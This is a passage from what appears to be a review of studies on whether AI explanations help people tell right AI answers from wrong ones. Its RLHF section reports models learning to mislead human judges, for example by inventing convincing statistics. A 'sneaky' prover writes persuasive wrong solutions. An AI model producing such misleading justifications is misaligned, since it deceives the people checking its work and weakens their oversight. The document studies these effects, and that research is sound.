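Khanna and colleagues use these results to argue against laws that require explanations from every high-risk AI system. They estimate that explaining every recommendation is worth $1.82 billion a year in healthcare worldwide, and that explaining only to less competent doctors would be worth $2.59 billion. They calculated both figures from the experiment, which did not test giving explanations selectively.

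The calculations also contain two errors. The paper multiplies the gain in accuracy by 500 million diagnoses a year and $11,000 per error, so a gain of 3.3 points should come to about $182 billion, a hundred times the published figure. The second error makes the selective policy look better than explaining everything. The paper credits the selective policy with 4.7 points, but that is the gain among the half of doctors who would get explanations. Averaged over all doctors, it is about 2.3 points, less than the 3.3 from explaining everything. Explaining only when the AI is confident would cover 52% of cases and gain 4.4 points in those, which is also 2.3 overall. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, since the AI was right on 74.4% of the cases above the confidence threshold and 73.4% of all cases.

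Withholding explanations can help only where they do more harm than good. In this experiment, that was true only for the competent but unsure students, and the net harm was less than a point.

### Longer explanations

Length appears to be part of what makes an explanation seem good. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had language models answer exam and trivia questions and asked 179 people to estimate the chance that each answer was right. The answers came with a long explanation, a short one, or only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The long explanations typically ran 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, the short ones 24 to 34, and the phrases nine.

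People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with only a phrase, and most confident when the explanation was long. The data were 25 times as likely if long and short explanations affected confidence differently as if they did not. Yet people who saw long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who saw only the phrase. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, they gave the right one the higher rating 54% of the time, compared with 57% for people who saw only the phrase and 50% for guessing.

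Both scores are low partly because of the experiment's design. Each answer could appear with "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" regardless of how confident the model was, and these phrases influenced people's ratings. In another experiment, where people saw the models' ordinary explanations, they scored about 59% to 60%. The models' internal confidence scored between 75% and 78%, so the explanations left out most of the available information about which answers were likely to be right.

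Most participants knew too little to check the exam answers. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of those same cases. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites earlier studies in which plausible advice led people to trust wrong information, especially when they knew little about the subject. An explanation's length may matter less to readers who can follow the argument.

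Longer explanations also contain more reasons, so the experiment does not separate the effect of length from the effect of content. An explanation can give a false reason for a correct answer. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. The answer, their velocity, was right, but one short explanation justified it by falsely claiming that velocity is conserved in collisions. A reader who remembered little physics could have found that claim reassuring.

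### Reasons without content

The most direct way to separate the effect of being given a reason from the effect of its content is to give people reasons that contain no information, which psychologists call placebic. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, in which someone asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. People agreed about as often when she said she had to make copies, which was obvious, as when she said she was in a hurry. The empty reason no longer helped when the request was larger. People may therefore accept empty reasons mainly when little is at stake, as is the case for most participants in online experiments.

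Evidence that empty reasons make people accept AI advice is still weak. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) cite work in which users found placebic explanations as satisfying as useful ones, but satisfaction is a poor guide to whether people follow advice. In their own experiments, a language model turned the factors behind forecasts of a household's electricity use into written explanations. These did not improve judgments of the forecasts on any of five tasks. The researchers also compared the explanations with contentless text and concluded that the presence of text, rather than its content, raised confidence.

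However, the judges in these experiments were language models standing in for people, and the effect was not consistent. In the first experiment, the judges estimated how far off each forecast was. Their average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 when they saw the underlying figures and 3.92 when they also saw the written explanation, but the difference was not significant.

There is slight evidence from the medical students that the promise of reasons matters by itself. Before reading the AI's advice, the students who were going to get explanations recorded that they expected the advice to make them slightly more certain. But most of them had already read explanations for earlier cases, so they may have been relying on experience.

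Other results suggest that the presence of an explanation is not the only reason people accept an answer. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) varied whether the AI's diagnosis of a chest X-ray was correct and whether its explanation was correct. Correct explanations misled people into agreeing with wrong diagnoses, while explanations full of errors hurt their performance when the diagnosis was right. If people responded only to the presence of an explanation, its errors would have made no difference. The finding stated in the title of *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) also suggests that wording matters, since deceptive and honest systems can both give reasons.

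Reasons can also take up attention without making people more likely to accept an answer. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that explanations drew people's gaze away from the shift plan they were deciding on. The paper likens this to the effect of placebic explanations, because people seemed to look at the reasons instead of checking the plan. Explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted recommendations or how confident they were, although several participants said explanations made them more willing to act on the advice.

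### Supposing that the answer is true

Older research on judgment suggests that people may be persuaded by an explanation because they engage with it. Derek Koehler's 1991 review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, covered experiments in which people explained why something might be true, such as why a particular team might win a match, and then became more confident that it was true. Koehler argues that to explain a possibility, a person has to suppose temporarily that it is true. This affects how she sees the problem, how she weighs the evidence and what further evidence she looks for, and some of these effects persist when she goes back to judging whether it is true.

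Reading an AI's explanation may have a similar effect. To follow an argument for a statin, the reader has to think of the patient as someone who needs one, and the results that favour it stand out. But the people in Koehler's review produced the explanations themselves, and reading someone else's reasons probably takes less commitment.

If people accept wrong answers because they barely read the explanations, closer reading should help. But if they accept them because they suppose that the answer is true, as Koehler's account holds, closer reading of a one-sided argument could make them more confident without making them more accurate.

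### Thinking before seeing the AI's reasons

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, favour the first view. As in the study of plates of food, they suspect that people avoid the effort of analysing each explanation, and argue that they rely instead on a general impression of the AI's competence. To counter this, they tested cognitive forcing, a method from medicine that interrupts quick decisions with steps such as checklists or enforced pauses.

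The 199 participants saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then a replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI was right on three-quarters of the meals. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so participants could have noticed that one was missing by comparing the list with the photograph.

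In the plain designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. One of these designs also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Of the three forcing designs, one made people choose before seeing the suggestion and explanation and then let them revise, one made them wait 30 seconds to see both, and one showed both only on request. The table gives results for the first part of the task, choosing which ingredient to remove.

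| | No AI | Plain explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed its suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals: chose the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Forcing also made no detectable difference over all meals, so people must also have rejected more right suggestions. The averages imply that acceptance of right suggestions fell by about five points, from about 72% with plain explanations to 67% with forcing. Acceptance of wrong suggestions fell by 16 points, so people probably became somewhat better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones on this choice.

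The improvement mostly disappears when both choices are counted. People followed the AI's complete wrong suggestion 30% of the time with plain explanations and 26% with forcing, but the difference was not significant. The same back-calculation gives about 46% and 41% for complete right suggestions.

The results fit the view that people do not think hard enough about explanations, but they don't rule out other causes. Every group with AI help also got explanations, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reading reasons carefully from that of having one's own answer. People who saw advice only on request could also decide without it. Koehler's account also predicts a benefit from answering first, since someone who has already picked out the rice is less likely to look at the plate as if the AI were right about the carrots.

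Mental effort alone does not easily explain another result. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much participants enjoy demanding thinking and found that, with plain explanations, those who enjoy it more followed 77% of the AI's wrong suggestions for the first choice, compared with 50% for those who enjoy it less. The second group was not more discerning. Part of their apparent independence was error, since they picked a different wrong ingredient 38% of the time, compared with 16% for the first group. Still, enjoying demanding thinking did not protect people from bad advice. Forcing helped the first group more, reducing their overreliance from 77% to 57%, while the second group's fall from 50% to 37% was not significant.

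### Lower reliance without better judgment

If reasons mainly make people more willing to accept answers, a warning could counteract that effect. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three remedies for overreliance on advice from language models: a disclaimer about relying on the model, highlighting of uncertain parts of its text, and advice that left the answer implicit. In a two-step design, the remedies reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

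A warning can lower acceptance of both wrong and right answers if it changes only a person's general readiness to accept answers (her criterion) and not her ability to tell right from wrong (her d′). With explanations, the invented reviewer who checks claims accepted 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If a warning cuts her acceptance of wrong answers to 40% and her d′ stays the same, her acceptance of right answers falls to about 72%. With an AI that is right on 80 of 100 claims, she then accepts two fewer wrong answers and about six fewer right ones.

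In some settings, participants also became more confident after wrongly relying on the advice or wrongly rejecting it. Bo and colleagues treat this as a sign of poor calibration. It is also a practical problem, because a person who feels surer of a mistake has less reason to check it.

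## How much an explanation reveals about whether the answer is right

A warning makes people more careful about every answer but does not help them pick out the wrong ones. An explanation can help them do that only if explanations of wrong answers differ from explanations of right ones in ways the reader can notice.

### Discriminative information

Suppose a reader knows the question, the AI's answer, how often the AI is right and whatever else she can work out for herself. Call all of this *K*. When she reads an explanation *E*, Bayes' rule gives the effect it should have on her odds that the answer is right:

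odds after = odds before × P(*E* | right, *K*) / P(*E* | wrong, *K*)

The fraction compares how often she would see such an explanation when the answer is right with how often she would see it when the answer is wrong. The further the fraction is above or below 1, the more the explanation should change her mind. The discriminative information in an AI's explanations is therefore how much its explanations for right answers differ from its explanations for wrong ones, given what the reader already knows.

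If the AI gives equally good reasons for right and wrong answers, the fraction is 1 and her confidence should not change, however good the reasons are. The extra weight that explained answers get in Khanna and colleagues' belief model would then be a mistake.

But explanations of wrong answers are sometimes worse than explanations of right ones. ChatGPT's argument against the true claim about Neptune implied that 14 is not more than 13. A reader who notices this has grounds to reject the verdict, though those grounds are weaker if explanations of right answers often contain noticeable flaws too.

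Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 claims, and readers notice a flaw in 20% of its explanations of wrong answers and 5% of its explanations of right ones.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader notices a flaw | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Reader notices no flaw | 76 | 16 | 83% |

If she notices a flaw in the explanation, her odds that the answer is right should fall from 4:1 to 1:1 (4 × 0.05 / 0.20). If she finds none, they should rise only to 4.75:1 (4 × 0.95 / 0.80), or about 83%, because readers also find no flaw in most explanations of wrong answers. If finding no flaw makes her 95% sure, she is overconfident, since about one in six of those answers is wrong.

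Before she reads the explanation, her uncertainty about whether the answer is right is 0.72 bits. Knowing whether the explanation has a flaw reduces that uncertainty by an average of 0.03 bits, or about 4%.

She also wouldn't gain anything by rejecting every answer with a flawed explanation, since she would catch four errors but reject four right answers. The flaws are more useful for deciding what to look up. If she checks those eight claims and settles them correctly, she is right on 84 of the 100. Checking eight claims at random would catch only 1.6 errors on average.

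### Explanations that follow from the question

Some explanations contain only what a perfect reasoner could derive from the question, but they can still help everyone else. Suppose an AI answers that 8,633 is not prime. To confirm this unaided, a reader might have to divide it by 24 smaller primes. If the AI adds that 8,633 is 89 × 97, she can confirm it with one multiplication. A perfect reasoner would learn nothing from the factors, but *K* includes only what this reader has worked out or could easily work out.

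A reader who multiplies the factors learns a great deal about whether the answer is right, because no pair will give the right product if the number is prime. Without multiplying, the reader learns almost nothing, since a false pair would look just as good. Fok and Weld argue that explanations rarely lead to complementary performance because they rarely let the person verify the answer.

### A score for explanations

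Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, published in April, propose a way to measure how well explanations help a rater, who may be a person or another language model, to judge answers. They first record whether a rater who sees only the answer judges it correctly. Together with whether the answer is right, this sorts the answers into four groups:

| | Rater correct without the explanation | Rater mistaken without the explanation |
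|---|---|---|
| AI right | Already accepted | Wrongly rejected |
| AI wrong | Already rejected | Wrongly accepted |

The score, called balanced verifiability, is the share of answers that a rater judges correctly *with* the explanation, averaged over the four groups with equal weight. A rater who accepts everything gets 100% on right answers and 0% on wrong ones, and so scores 0.5 no matter how accurate the AI is. A rater who never changes a verdict after seeing the explanation also scores 0.5.

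However, a score above 0.5 does not prove that explanations help, because raters can be inconsistent. A rater who has an independent 80% chance of being correct each time, regardless of what she reads, will score about 0.8. The score is better for comparing explanations than for judging one set by itself.

To see whether language models could stand in for people, Zhu and colleagues gave 19 university students answers to 40 competition-style mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Each student judged eight answers without explanations and eight with them, and never saw the same problem twice. They judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without explanations and 80.9% with them.

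Each condition had at most 152 judgments, so that gap is about four judgments. The data are compatible with explanations causing a drop of about 11 percentage points or a gain of about six. The students were also unusually capable, and people who can already judge most answers correctly have little to gain from an explanation. They had passed a screening test that required them to find errors in a language model's solutions.

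Three language models judged the same 40 answers:

| | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, immediate verdict | 55.0% | 84.8% |
| Language models, reasoning first | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| Students | 83.6% | 80.9% |

The rise from 55.0% to 84.8% fits the idea that explanations help a reader who has not worked out the steps, but it overstates the benefit. Zhu and colleagues picked the 40 problems so that immediate verdicts without explanations would be wrong on about half of them, so the starting figure was almost bound to be low.

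For the rest of the study, they used only language models as raters. The models reasoned briefly when they saw an answer alone and gave an immediate verdict when they saw an explanation, because those settings produced the closest agreement with the students. The two settings scored 0.48 and 0.50 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Scores in this range are usually considered moderate, though Zhu and colleagues call them high.

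### Better models, readier acceptance

Developers usually start with a base language model that predicts text, train it on example answers, and then train it to give responses that people or other models rate more highly. Zhu and colleagues followed two small open models through these stages. The table shows one of them, Tulu3.1-8B, on grade-school mathematics. The acceptance rates average the two groups in each row of the score, so they are not the rates a user would see.

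| Stage | AI's accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32% | 67% | 20% | 0.74 |
| After example answers | 66% | 91% | 21% | 0.85 |
| After preference training | 82% | 93% | 29% | 0.82 |
| Final model | 88% | 94% | 26% | 0.84 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the score stagnates while accuracy improves, but in their detailed figures both models ended with a higher score than their base versions on all four benchmarks. Preference training lowered the score only on grade-school mathematics.

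The same figures support the worry that training makes explanations more persuasive. In all eight combinations of model and benchmark, preference training raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, by 1 to 12 points for right answers and 2 to 8 points for wrong ones. On grade-school mathematics, where raters already accepted 91% of right answers, most of the increase was for wrong ones. Some of this may be because the trained models make fewer easy mistakes, so the mistakes that remain are harder to spot.

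Zhu and colleagues compared seven models from different developers and found that the more accurate ones tended to have lower scores. The evidence for this is thin in mathematics. DeepSeek-V3 got only 1.5% of 200 competition problems wrong, so half of its score depends on about three answers. Llama4-Maverick, which was right on 90% of those problems, had the highest score.

The factual benchmarks contain more errors to study. The next table compares DeepSeek-V3 with OLMo2-7B, a much smaller model, using the same kind of averages. The last column is a rough d′ calculated from them.

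| Benchmark and model | AI's accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Score | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions), OLMo2-7B | 56% | 65% | 34% | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| MMLU, DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 96% | 84% | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions), OLMo2-7B | 29% | 61% | 25% | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 96% | 72% | 0.62 | 1.13 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), OLMo2-7B | 42% | 72% | 38% | 0.67 | 0.89 |
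| TruthfulQA, DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 89% | 75% | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Raters accepted far more of DeepSeek-V3's answers, both right and wrong, than OLMo2-7B's. On the exam questions, they were about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones with either model, or slightly better with DeepSeek-V3. Their discrimination clearly fell only on TruthfulQA. The score drops in all three cases because it penalises a rater who leans towards accepting answers, even if her d′ stays the same.

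This may be because the raters, which were cheap, fast models, lacked the knowledge to catch a stronger model's mistakes, rather than because of more persuasive writing. To separate the two causes, raters would need to judge identical explanations attributed to different models, as Zhu and colleagues suggest. All seven models also date from 2025 or earlier.

### Rewriting explanations

An AI that rewrites an explanation without consulting anything else cannot make it more informative to a perfect reader, but it may make flaws easier for an ordinary reader to see. Zhu and colleagues tested rewrites in three styles: numbered steps, formal prose and a shorter text without repetition. On grade-school mathematics, all three styles lowered the score for every model tested, by 0.015 to 0.080. The effects on other benchmarks were small and mixed.

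Zhu and colleagues tried restyling explanations because earlier studies had found that simpler or better-organised ones helped people catch errors. Their result does not refute those studies, since a layout that saves effort could help a tired reviewer a great deal but barely affect a language model.

Adding expressions of doubt did not work either. Zhu and colleagues ranked responses by three measures of the model's confidence and rewrote the least confident ones to sound uncertain. If low confidence had reliably marked the wrong answers, the score would have peaked when they rewrote only some of the responses. In most cases it was highest when they rewrote all of them or none, and the gain was usually below 0.02.

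They had more success when they used information from outside the explanation. For mathematics, a model compared the response with several alternative responses to the same question and rewrote the explanation to expose doubtful steps. This raised the score for all three models on both mathematics benchmarks, by 0.024 to 0.083. The method was inconsistent on factual questions and lowered the TruthfulQA score for two of the three models. Comparing responses can expose a calculation error that appears in only some of them, but it can miss a false belief that several of them repeat.

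For factual questions, Zhu and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each claim in the explanation. The rewritten explanation included a visible note wherever that model found an error or could not verify a claim. This raised the score by 0.026 to 0.086 across three models and two benchmarks. Of Llama3.1-8B's wrong MMLU answers that raters would have accepted from the answer alone, they rejected 51%, up from 29%.

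The gains are modest, and the scores vary between the paper's tables. The final version of Tulu3.1-8B scores 0.84, 0.79 and 0.76 on grade-school mathematics in three different tables. Only language models judged the rewritten explanations, so the benefit to people is unknown. The fact-checks came from a much more capable model than those that wrote the answers, and a user with access to that model could just ask it the question. A fairer test would compare the rewritten explanations with a bare statement of how many alternatives agreed or how many claims failed the check.

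### When the explanation itself is wrong

People can benefit from the differences between explanations only if they respond to them. *Fool Me Once?* tested this with 85 doctors and medical students, most of them trained in reading chest X-rays but not specialists. Each judged 80 cases in which an AI suggested a diagnosis. The AI gave no explanation for 20 cases, a heatmap for 20, a written explanation for 20 and both for 20. It was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained, separately from whether the diagnosis was right.

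Explanations of wrong diagnoses generally contained less correct information, so a participant who could judge an explanation's accuracy had a clue to whether the diagnosis was right. Participants made some use of this clue when they saw a heatmap and text together. When a right diagnosis came with a relatively accurate explanation, or a wrong one with a relatively inaccurate explanation, they were 6.3 percentage points more accurate than with the diagnosis alone.

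With text alone, participants responded less to its accuracy. When a wrong diagnosis came with relatively accurate text, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with it than if they had seen no explanation. When a right diagnosis came with relatively inaccurate text, they did 6.6 points better than with heatmaps, apparently because they went along with the text anyway. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it gave written explanations and an average of 63.8% of the time when it gave other kinds. They also liked written explanations best, and thought the AI was 17% less accurate with heatmaps than with text, although its accuracy was the same.

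Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. The result might be different in practice, because the researchers selected cases to cover the whole range of explanation quality. If a product's inaccurate explanations nearly always accompanied wrong diagnoses, people would gain more from paying attention to the explanations.

In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) attached wrong explanations to right answers. They asked 160 people, in four groups of 40, to say whether buildings were Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. GPT-4o supplied the advice, and the wrong explanations described features that did not belong to the style it had named.

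| | Accuracy with the help | Accuracy afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| AI's answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| With correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| With wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

Because the AI's advice was always right, the accuracy of the groups with AI help equals the share of answers they accepted. People were 6.5 points less likely to accept an answer with a wrong explanation than with a correct one, so the content of the explanation mattered to them. But they accepted 86% of answers with wrong explanations, even though they could open a description of each style at any time. Wrong explanations did not significantly reduce acceptance compared with the answer alone.

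Spitzer and colleagues interpret the larger number of rejections in the wrong-explanation group as overreliance, but these people were rejecting right advice. The experiment, like the X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues, included no wrong advice, so it cannot measure how well people tell right advice from wrong. If wrong explanations are more common with wrong answers, it would be sensible to trust an answer somewhat less when its explanation is wrong, even though doing so made people less accurate here.

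The wrong explanations may also have taught people the wrong features. Without AI help, the group that saw them did worse on later buildings than the group that saw correct explanations, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.085, which the researchers counted as significant). Someone who learns to recognise Art Deco by the wrong features will find it harder to notice flaws in the next explanation.

### Training for approval

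A developer can unintentionally make explanations less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the original model to get high predicted ratings. If raters notice inconsistent arguments but miss subtly false ones, the training rewards the model for removing inconsistencies, whether or not the answer improves.

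Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this with two small models of about seven billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier questions cannot explain the change.

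| Training signal | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions: ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions: general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs: two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved their outputs more often, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points, and misjudged them more often, by 15.6, 7.4 and 14.4 points. If the models' accuracy stayed the same, subtracting the rise in errors from the rise in approval and halving the result gives the change in the share of outputs that were right and accepted. That share fell by 4.8 points, rose by 1.0 and did not change. People therefore accepted many more wrong outputs but few or no additional right ones, so they became worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

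Before training, the model's argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and their causal errors were harder to see. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but the later inventions were more convincing. In one case, it made up economic statistics, and a judge cited them as a reason to agree.

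The programs became harder to read and had fewer of the obvious errors that judges looked for first, so the judges relied on tests they wrote themselves. One wrong program passed all the judges' tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The version written before training passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the first test a judge tried.

In the worked case at the start of this section, such training might cut the share of wrong explanations with a noticeable flaw from 20% to 5%, the same as for right ones. An explanation with no noticeable flaw would then give the reader no reason to raise her confidence above 80%. If she still raised it to 83%, or to 95%, she would be relying on a difference that training had removed.

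Judges used the full three minutes for the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards, so lack of effort does not explain why they got worse. But they might have caught more errors with no time limit. Training for the programs also used two simple tests instead of human ratings, which Wen and colleagues chose because the results resembled people's judgments. Zhu and colleagues' results for preference training are in the same direction with more recent models, but the increases were much smaller and the judges were language models.

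### Training a model to be checked

Rewarding a model only for right answers can also make its explanations harder to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4-family model this way on grade-school mathematics. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

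Kirchner and colleagues tried to preserve the differences between right and wrong solutions by training a small model, the verifier, together with a much larger one, the prover. Instructions tell the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. Each round has two steps:

- The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones, using examples that include the prover's solutions from earlier rounds.
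- The prover learns to get high scores from the verifier, with right solutions when it is helpful and wrong solutions when it is sneaky.

The prover loses a point for any solution that the verifier scores at or below the average for that problem and role. If the score is above the average, the prover gains the difference when the solution suits its role and loses the difference when it does not. The sneaky solutions give the verifier persuasive errors to learn from. If confident language raises the scores of wrong solutions as much as those of right ones, the verifier should learn to ignore it. The helpful prover then has to earn high scores with features that wrong solutions cannot easily imitate, such as steps that follow from one another.

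In theory, the helpful prover writes only correct solutions, and the verifier should accept all of them, which Kirchner and colleagues call completeness. The verifier should also reject every wrong solution that any similar prover could write, which they call soundness. Real models only approach these properties, but the verifier did become harder to fool over successive rounds.

The benefit seemed to carry over to people. Contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and considerably more accurate. The prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for right answers, and Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

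Human accuracy can rise just because more of the solutions are right, so interpreting the human results requires knowing whether right and wrong solutions were equally common in each round. Contractors also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, whose flaws grew smaller and more isolated. This decline is consistent with the small verifier being a fair stand-in for a hurried person, but the evidence comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed.

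The size of the verifier matters too. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to follow. Training became unstable with a verifier 10,000 times smaller, and the prover did poorly on both accuracy and clarity. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed these failures.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest avoiding the legibility tax by separating the reasoning a model uses to find an answer from the proof it shows to readers. Kim and Lee address the same problem in *Mitigating legibility tax with decoupled prover-verifier games* (2026). Kirchner and colleagues' training relied on problems with known answers, which are easy to find in school mathematics but much scarcer for medical advice or innovation proposals.

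## Explanations that argue for and against an answer

Asking an existing model to argue both for and against an answer is much simpler than training a model to be easier to check. Bansal and colleagues tried something similar, giving reasons for the AI's top two answers, but accuracy did not improve significantly. Later researchers have tested fuller arguments, some written by language models and some by people.

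### Two-sided and contrastive explanations

Si and colleagues produced a two-sided explanation by asking ChatGPT to argue both for and against the claim that Joe Torre managed the New York Yankees to four World Series championships and ranks third in baseball history with 2,326 wins as a manager. The claim was false because Torre ranks fifth. The opposing text gave the correct rank, while the supporting text repeated that he ranks third.

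A contrastive explanation gives the reason for choosing one answer rather than a named alternative. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) asked people to pick exercises for fictional characters, such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommended pilates. It explained that resistance training, which many people would choose for her, may build muscle better, but that pilates does more for flexibility. The explanation covered both options but supported only pilates.

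The terms vary between papers. Si and colleagues call their two-sided explanations contrastive, and Palod and colleagues call theirs dual.

Either kind of explanation could lower acceptance just by making people more doubtful, as a warning does. A two-sided explanation could also improve discrimination by letting them compare arguments. Suppose that arguments for true statements are, on average, more convincing than arguments for false ones by *δ* standard deviations. A reader who sees only the argument for the AI's answer has a d′ of *δ*. A reader who sees both arguments can subtract one impression from the other. The difference averages +*δ* when the AI is right and −*δ* when it is wrong. If the two impressions vary independently, the spread of the difference is √2 times as large as that of a single impression, so

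d′ with both sides = 2*δ* / √2 ≈ 1.41 × *δ*

If *δ* is 0.5, a reader with a neutral criterion would accept about 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones after reading one argument, and about 64% and 36% after reading both. The subtraction also cancels anything that makes both arguments more convincing by the same amount, such as a fluent style. But if the model argues as convincingly for false statements as for true ones, *δ* is zero and the comparison is useless.

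A contrastive explanation could help by showing the difference that the choice depends on. Someone who knows that Natalie wants to be more flexible can consider whether pilates is better for that. When the AI is wrong, this should work best if the alternative in the explanation is the right answer.

### Both sides of a factual claim

Si and colleagues' experiment, a 2023 preprint published in 2024, used the ChatGPT of summer 2023, which is now long out of date. They recruited 80 people, divided them into five groups of 16, and gave each person 20 claims to judge, half of them true. The groups saw different material:

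- the claim only
- ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia
- ChatGPT's verdict with a one-sided explanation, based on those paragraphs
- ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim, side by side, without its verdict
- the paragraphs together with the verdict and one-sided explanation

ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table separates people's accuracy on those claims from their accuracy on the rest.

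| | Accuracy, ChatGPT right | Accuracy, ChatGPT wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |
| Paragraphs and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |

An accuracy of 35% on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong means that people accepted 65% of its wrong verdicts. The d′ values were calculated for this report from the group averages. Three of the groups never saw ChatGPT's verdicts, so their d′ values compare how often their own answers matched its right verdicts with how often they matched its wrong ones.

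Compared with one-sided explanations, two-sided explanations raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong and lowered it from 87% to 73% when the verdict was right. Both differences were statistically significant. People who saw both sides agreed with ChatGPT less often (the criterion went from −0.76 to −0.23), but they distinguished its right verdicts from its wrong ones about as well as people who saw one side (d′ was 0.76 and 0.74, respectively). With 16 people in each group, the d′ estimate is rough, but it shows no sign of the improvement that comparing arguments ought to bring.

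Agreement may have dropped partly because people who saw both sides were given no recommendation to adopt. The one-sided explanation came with a recommendation, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of arguing both sides from the effect of withholding the recommendation.

Two-sided explanations also lowered overall accuracy by about six points, because accuracy fell 14 points on the 78% of claims that ChatGPT got right and rose 21 points on the 22% it got wrong. At those rates, they would raise overall accuracy only if ChatGPT were right less than 60% of the time. Even on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, accuracy was not significantly higher with two-sided explanations (56%) than with the Wikipedia paragraphs (54%). The paragraphs took longer to use, however, at about 2.5 minutes per claim compared with one minute for a one-sided explanation.

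About 42% of people's comments on two-sided explanations suggest that they judged which side was stronger. One person wrote that the supporting text seemed to be "trying too hard". In another 27%, people noted that both sides led to the same conclusion. For one false claim, about the sale of "the only verified original sled prop" from the film *Citizen Kane*, both of ChatGPT's texts acknowledged that there was more than one sled, although the supporting text still called the claim true. Sometimes ChatGPT did not follow its instructions and produced two arguments for the same verdict.

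Such slips help a reader because they show that the model could not make a good case for the wrong side. But a model that is better at arguing for any side will presumably make fewer of them. The texts about Joe Torre contained no such slip. ChatGPT stated the false rank as plainly as the true one, so a reader who did not know his rank had little basis for telling which was true.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing reasons against the AI's answer only when a user's trust is high, in the hope of reducing overreliance without an equal increase in underreliance. The counterarguments will appear where they are needed if people trust the AI most on the answers it gets wrong. But if their trust is unrelated to its errors, the counterarguments will also lead them to reject some right answers, as ChatGPT's did.

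### Both sides of an exam answer

In their May 2026 study of exam problems, Palod and colleagues showed the AI's answer to all five groups, including the one given two-sided explanations, so their experiment tests the second argument more cleanly than Si and colleagues' did. The d′ values are again calculated from the published rates.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | "False trust" |
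|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 47.3% |
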